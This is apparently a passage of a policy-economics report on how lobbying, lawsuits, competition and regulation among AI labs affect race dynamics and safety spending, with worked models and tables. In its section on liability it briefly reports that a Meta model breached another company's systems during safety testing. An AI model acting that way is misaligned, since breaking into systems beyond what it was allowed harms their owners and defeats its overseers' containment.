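Naudé and Dimitri call ρᵢ the team's competition coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient keeps spending until any other team would make a loss by competing, so the others stay out. Suppose two teams compete for a $10 billion prize, both with *b* at 0.1 and *c* at 1. If *a* is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker one, their coefficients are 0.7 and 0.5. The weaker team would make a loss once total spending passed $5 billion, so it spends nothing. The stronger team has a 70 percent chance of success, so its average winnings are $7 billion, and it spends all of that even though it has no active rival.

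If the stronger team wants profit rather than the highest chance of winning, it spends only $1.5 billion, the weaker team enters with $3.5 billion, and total spending falls to $5 billion. Several teams can also compete if their coefficients are equal. A second prize, such as income from a model that is good but not dominant, makes teams spend more. All three conditions probably help explain why several labs now compete at the frontier.

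Which teams are strongest can also change. In 2018 Naudé and Dimitri named Amazon, IBM and Google as the leaders in American AI patents. Goldstein and Salib note that Google seemed the obvious future monopolist in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. Rules that exclude weak companies today might therefore barely affect the current race but keep out a future leader.

### The price of a slower race

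A fight that drives out a frontier lab could slow the race, but it would also hurt customers. In the textbook market, going from three equal suppliers to two reduces customers' gains by 21 percent. If American users lost that share of their $183 billion surplus, the loss would be about $38 billion a year, more than 100 times what the political, legal and licensing fights waste. The true loss could be much smaller if open models kept prices down. Most legal and compliance costs hit start-ups hardest, and driving out a start-up that wasn't developing frontier models could raise prices without slowing the race.

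An industry with fewer labs would also be better at seeking rents, so it could win more laws that protect it. In the earlier example, ten labs lobbying separately for a law worth $10 billion to them in total had a 9 percent chance of winning. Two labs that each stood to gain $5 billion would have a 33 percent chance, and total spending on the fight would rise from $0.9 billion to $3.3 billion.

Two labs may also be enough for a dangerous race, as in the models by Fudenberg and Koh. In the model by Choi and colleagues, each of two firms can release its AI immediately or test it first. An early release wins customers. If the firms' systems are similar, one is more likely to be safe when the other is, and this correlation makes an early lead more valuable. Both firms may then release too early, even though they would earn more if both waited. When the risk is higher, they may instead release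 too late, because each waits to see what happens to the other.

Even a monopolist might release a dangerous product too soon. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm's incentives match society's only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of customers' gains to its profit. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and the firm would pay $1 billion of it. The other $9 billion is nine times the firm's share, so customers' gains would also have to be nine times its profit, or $18 billion if the profit were $2 billion. If customers gained less, the firm would be too willing to take the risk.

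Mergers in one country also leave foreign competitors in place. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because a catastrophe would hurt every rival no matter who caused it, the danger doesn't affect each rival's decision, and the fear of coming second dominates. If so, a single American lab might race a Chinese one as hard as several American labs had raced each other.

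Governments could try to slow the race without reducing competition among private labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private labs to be more careful. This would work only if the project stayed cautious when it fell behind, which might be difficult for a government that saw AGI as a national contest.

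## Judging what these fights do to safety spending

Fights over AI rents probably take very little money from safety work, because they cost little compared with what labs can raise. They can do more damage by making a lead more valuable, or by producing rules that let one company leave safety to another. Some fights may help, since a lab that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Nobody can check any of this against safety budgets, because labs don't publish comparable figures.

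### What labs disclose about safety

Research budgets are easier to find. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Eli Lilly. But that total doesn't show how much went to safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, and a trust can elect most of its board. These arrangements let Anthropic spend more on safety than would maximise its profit, but don't commit it to any amount. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

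A published figure would also depend on what the lab counted as safety work. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 100 study how to keep control of more capable models, 300 look for users planning cyberattacks, and 600 train models to stop giving careless or offensive answers. The lab could truthfully say that 2, 8 or 20 percent of its staff work on safety. The 600 also make the product easier to sell, so a lab with no interest in preventing catastrophes would still employ them. Computing power is just as hard to divide, because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

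Independent surveys mostly grade labs on what they do and publish, not on what they spend. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and gave none a score above C+.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
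| Meta | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public material. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, so a company that did a lot of safety work in secret would still get a poor grade. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers became less open about their models in 2025 and rarely report results on responsible AI tests.

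Even so, a rough comparison with the cost of rent fights is possible. In the model of the AI race described earlier, Gan assumes that labs use 50 percent of their computing for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. If Anthropic divided its research budget in the same proportions, it would spend about $1.8 billion a year on safety. That figure is an illustration based on an assumption, but even 1 percent of Anthropic's research budget would be $97 million in the first half of 2026, or 27 times what the company spent on federal lobbying.

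The same is true of the industry as a whole. All sides together spend $445 million a year on rent fights. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic spend on safety only if safety gets less than 0.64 percent of their combined research budgets.

Campaign money is harder to classify. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action may lead to safer AI, but it doesn't itself make any model safer, so it belongs with political spending. Shortly before the midterms, Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that other supporters of safety rules had also become large donors. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter, while super PACs that favour safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. Some of those donors might otherwise have paid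 for safety research. If a researcher and their computing cost $1 million a year, $40 million would fund 40 researchers for a year.

### When lobbying takes money from safety

A simple model shows when rent-seeking crowds out safety. Suppose a lab divides a budget *M* among capability research, *x*, safety, *s*, and rent-seeking, *z*. One more dollar is worth *a*/*x* in capability, *b*/*s* in safety and *v*/*z* in rent-seeking, so doubling any of the three budgets halves the value of the next dollar spent on it. A larger political prize raises *v*. The lab moves money around until the next dollar is worth the same in all three, which gives

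*s* = *M* · *b*/(*a* + *b* + *v*)

If the lab can raise as much money as it likes, it instead spends on each activity until the next dollar brings in only what it costs to raise. Safety spending then depends on *b* and the cost of raising money, but not on *v*.

For example, let *M* be $20 billion, *a* $18 billion, *b* $1.9 billion and *v* $0.1 billion. The next dollar is then worth exactly a dollar in every use. In the table, a lab with easy access to capital is assumed to be able to raise each extra dollar at a cost of one dollar.

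| $ billion | Capability | Safety | Rent-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.0 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Political prize ten times larger, fixed budget | 17.2 | 1.82 | 0.96 |
| Political prize ten times larger, easy access to capital | 18.0 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Political prize ten times larger, fixed budget, capability spending can't fall | 18.0 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Capability research 10% more valuable, fixed budget | 18.2 | 1.74 | 0.09 |

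With a fixed budget, making the political prize ten times larger cuts safety spending by only 4 percent, because most of the extra lobbying money comes out of the much larger capability budget. With easy access to capital, safety spending does not fall.

Anthropic is close to the second case. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, enough to pay for everyone's fights over rents at the current rate for almost 300 years. OpenAI is losing billions of dollars each quarter, so it could come closer to having a fixed budget if investors became reluctant to fund it.

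Safety would lose more of its budget if the lab couldn't cut anything else. In the table, it loses almost a third when capability spending can't fall. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If a lab with such commitments ran short of cash, it would still have to pay for its chips and might cut safety staff instead. But the lab could move some of those chips to safety research, because the commitments don't determine how it uses them.

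A lab with plenty of money can still run short of chips, skilled staff and managers' time. Safety researchers compete for chips with capability research and customers, but not with lawyers and lobbyists, who use hardly any. Skilled staff's time is more of a concern, since a researcher who spends a month preparing evidence for a court isn't running experiments.

These fights may affect safety most by taking up senior managers' time. Suppose a lab's ten most senior people together work 25,000 hours a year, including 2,500 on safety, and a lawsuit takes up 1,250 hours. If they cut all their other work proportionally, safety loses 125 hours. If product launches and fundraising can't wait, safety could lose all 1,250, half its total. No lab publishes such figures, so this loss could be large without showing up in any budget.

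### A larger prize and looser controls

The last row of the table suggests that the laws labs win by lobbying can be a bigger danger to safety spending than the cost of lobbying. A law that makes being ahead more profitable also makes capability research more valuable. When the budget is fixed, a 10 percent rise in that value takes $157 million from safety, about twice as much as the tenfold rise in the political prize. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites industry insiders who said the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

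A valuable lead can also make labs less careful without changing what they spend. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models companies that each decide how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser controls make a company's product stronger but may cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The company with the loosest controls determines the danger, so any company with tighter controls gives up an advantage without reducing the danger. All the companies therefore end up with the same controls.

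How loose those controls are depends on the company that most wants to win. Let *w* be the value of winning to that company, divided by its loss from a catastrophe, and let *d* be the decisiveness of the contest. With *N* companies, a level of control can last only if

*dw*(*N* − 1)/(*N*² + *Nw*) ≤ ε

Here ε is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when controls become 1 percent looser. Suppose two companies compete, *d* is 1, and winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The companies will keep loosening their controls until loosening them by another 1 percent would cut the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 0.024 percent. If *d* is 4, they will continue until it would cut that chance by 0.095 percent.

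A legal privilege that makes winning more valuable to one company can therefore loosen the controls at all of them, if that company becomes the most eager to win. Polborn also finds that two rivals can be more reckless than three or more, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the opposite, but in their model, more firms means less money for each to spend on safety, whereas restraint in Polborn's model only makes a company less competitive.

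### Making labs pay for harm

Some lawsuits give labs a direct reason to spend more on safety. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and every $100 million of safety work halves that chance. A lab that expects to pay for all the harm will spend about $279 million, because beyond that each extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

| Share of the harm the lab pays for | Safety spending | Remaining chance of harm |
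|---|---|---|
| 100% | $279 million | 1.4% |
| 25% | $79 million | 5.8% |
| 10% | Nothing | 10% |

If the lab bears only 10 percent of the harm, its first dollar of safety work would save it only 69 cents, so it does none. If a court case raised the lab's share from 25 to 100 percent, the total cost of safety work and expected harm would fall by about $233 million. Two years of a major lawsuit cost about $64 million, so a case like this could be well worth fighting.

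The effect on safety spending depends on which harm the lab has to pay for. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement gives developers a reason to buy the books they use, but not to check whether a model helps people make weapons. Hashim and Irwin describe a case closer to the example, in which eight state attorneys general are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. If they win, OpenAI will have more reason to protect young users.

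Liability could also improve how labs contain their models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta became the third major lab to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Labs would have more reason to isolate their tests if they had to pay for such breaches, but they might also say less about what went wrong if disclosure led straight to a lawsuit.

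Liability works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $1.5 trillion can't pay for $15 trillion of damage, so it would bear at most a tenth of the cost, and in a bad enough catastrophe there would be nobody left to sue. Larger court awards can't fix this, because a lab that expects a disaster to bankrupt it would lose no more under a larger award.

### Leaving safety to someone else

Most people use AI through products that several companies have worked on, and each may hope that another will pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider can pay for safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can also pay for training that helps only itself.

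The provider may do too little safety training, because it pays for the training before it negotiates fees. Suppose the training would cost $6 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. If the provider could recover only half of the savings through higher fees, it would get $5 million and wouldn't do the training, even though the total gain would be $4 million after costs. No single agency would pay $6 million to save $1 million either. If the provider could recover 70 percent, it would go ahead. A lab that wins a larger share of the surplus from its customers may therefore have more reason to make its model safe.

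Competition between the agencies, by contrast, generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals. Tsoy's model covers only minor errors, which damage an agency's reputation or lead to fines. A catastrophe would hurt every company at once, so preventing one wouldn't win customers in the same way.

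A weak rule can make it easier to leave safety to someone else. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a field such as medicine. The developer chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more.

Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $2 million, which the two companies split equally, and adding *u* units costs a company *u*² million dollars. Without any rule, each adds half a unit. If the developer added none, the specialist would still add only half a unit, and both would lose sales.

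Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have 0.9 units. The developer can do nothing and let the specialist bring the product up to the legal minimum. The product then has 0.9 units instead of 1.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety of finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
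| Finished product needs 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | $0.90 million | $0.09 million |
| Developer must add 0.7 and finished product needs 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | $0.91 million | $0.91 million |

In this example, any safety minimum between 0.75 and 1 that applies only to the finished product makes it less safe. A minimum of 1.2 makes it safer but leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules for both companies can make the product safer and increase both companies' profits, because each can count on the other to do its part.

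Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect in many versions of their model, but Tsoy does not find it. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not directly modeling competition between specialists. The risk of backfiring is therefore probably greatest where a specialist has few competitors. The effect also gives general-purpose labs a reason to lobby for rules that cover only particular uses of AI, since a lab could call such a rule a safety measure and still profit from doing less safety work.

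### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" refers to bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops had to close. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, arguing that safety advocates give laws a moral justification while established labs shape the details so that the costs fall mainly on smaller competitors. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

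R Street accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but argues that their sincerity doesn't change the result. It notes that competition has cut the quality-adjusted price of AI by about 80 percent since 2023, which gives established labs good reason to want protection.

Secrecy makes capture harder to rule out. Nolan reports that critics fault the White House for keeping its framework for testing AI models private after reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. They fear that companies that have seen it will get a head start. A smaller lab can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, even if the test is sensible.

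The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. This could mean that Anthropic wants credit for supporting regulation without having to give up much. But if its main aim were to burden smaller rivals, the stricter bill might have served it better. It may also simply have thought SB 1047 was badly written.

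A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from strict fire codes, but fire is still a real danger. In the earlier example of a dominant firm, a costly rule earned the firm $6 and left society $54 worse off. If the rule had also prevented $100 of harm, it would have been worth having, and the firm would still have earned its $6. The useful questions are whether the danger is real and whether a cheaper rule would reduce it as much. Opponents of regulation often have money at stake too, so their claims should be judged the same way.

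R Street would rather rely on private governance, such as voluntary standards and insurers that charge careless developers more. Insurance could work for ordinary accidents, but only if developers are liable for them. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Large labs could also dominate a private standards body, just as R Street fears they will dominate a public regulator.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

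The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 29, 2026. Its signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
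3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord has no penalties and sets no minimum for safety spending. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, while *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

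The accord may still lead to more safety work. A board committee that reads an outsider's critical report will find it harder to ignore a problem, and the companies say that governments may eventually turn the four layers into law. But companies don't have to publish the audits, so outsiders may not be able to tell a thorough one from a formality. The companies' regular meetings on safety standards could prevent duplicate work, but would also let six large companies write standards that smaller ones may later have to follow.

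### Requiring every lab to do more safety research

A stricter policy would make every lab use a minimum share of its computing for safety. Gan calculates what would happen in the racing model:

| Computing used for safety | Used for capability research | Left for customers | Chance of catastrophe | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
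| 25% | 75% | None | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Requiring labs to devote 25 percent to safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 21 percentage points, but labs also race faster. Safer models make delay less useful, so each lab has less reason to hold back. By Gan's formulas, the chance would have fallen to about 46 percent if labs had kept capability research at 50 percent of computing. Racing faster therefore cancels about a quarter of the gain. If audits make safety research more productive instead of larger, racing faster cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

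The table probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. With 25 percent of computing going to safety, the model's labs leave nothing for customers, because income from customers doesn't affect their choices. A real lab that needs revenue would use more of its computing to serve customers and speed up less.

Where the extra computing for safety research comes from also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator that can take it from customers or from capability research, but limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Taking computing only from customers, and using more of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower, without delaying any new capability. In both cases, the remaining risk is within one percentage point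 of that under the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

That calculation keeps the pace of capability research fixed. If labs were still free to speed up, they could race by using more of the computing left for customers. A minimum for safety would therefore work better alongside a maximum for capability research.
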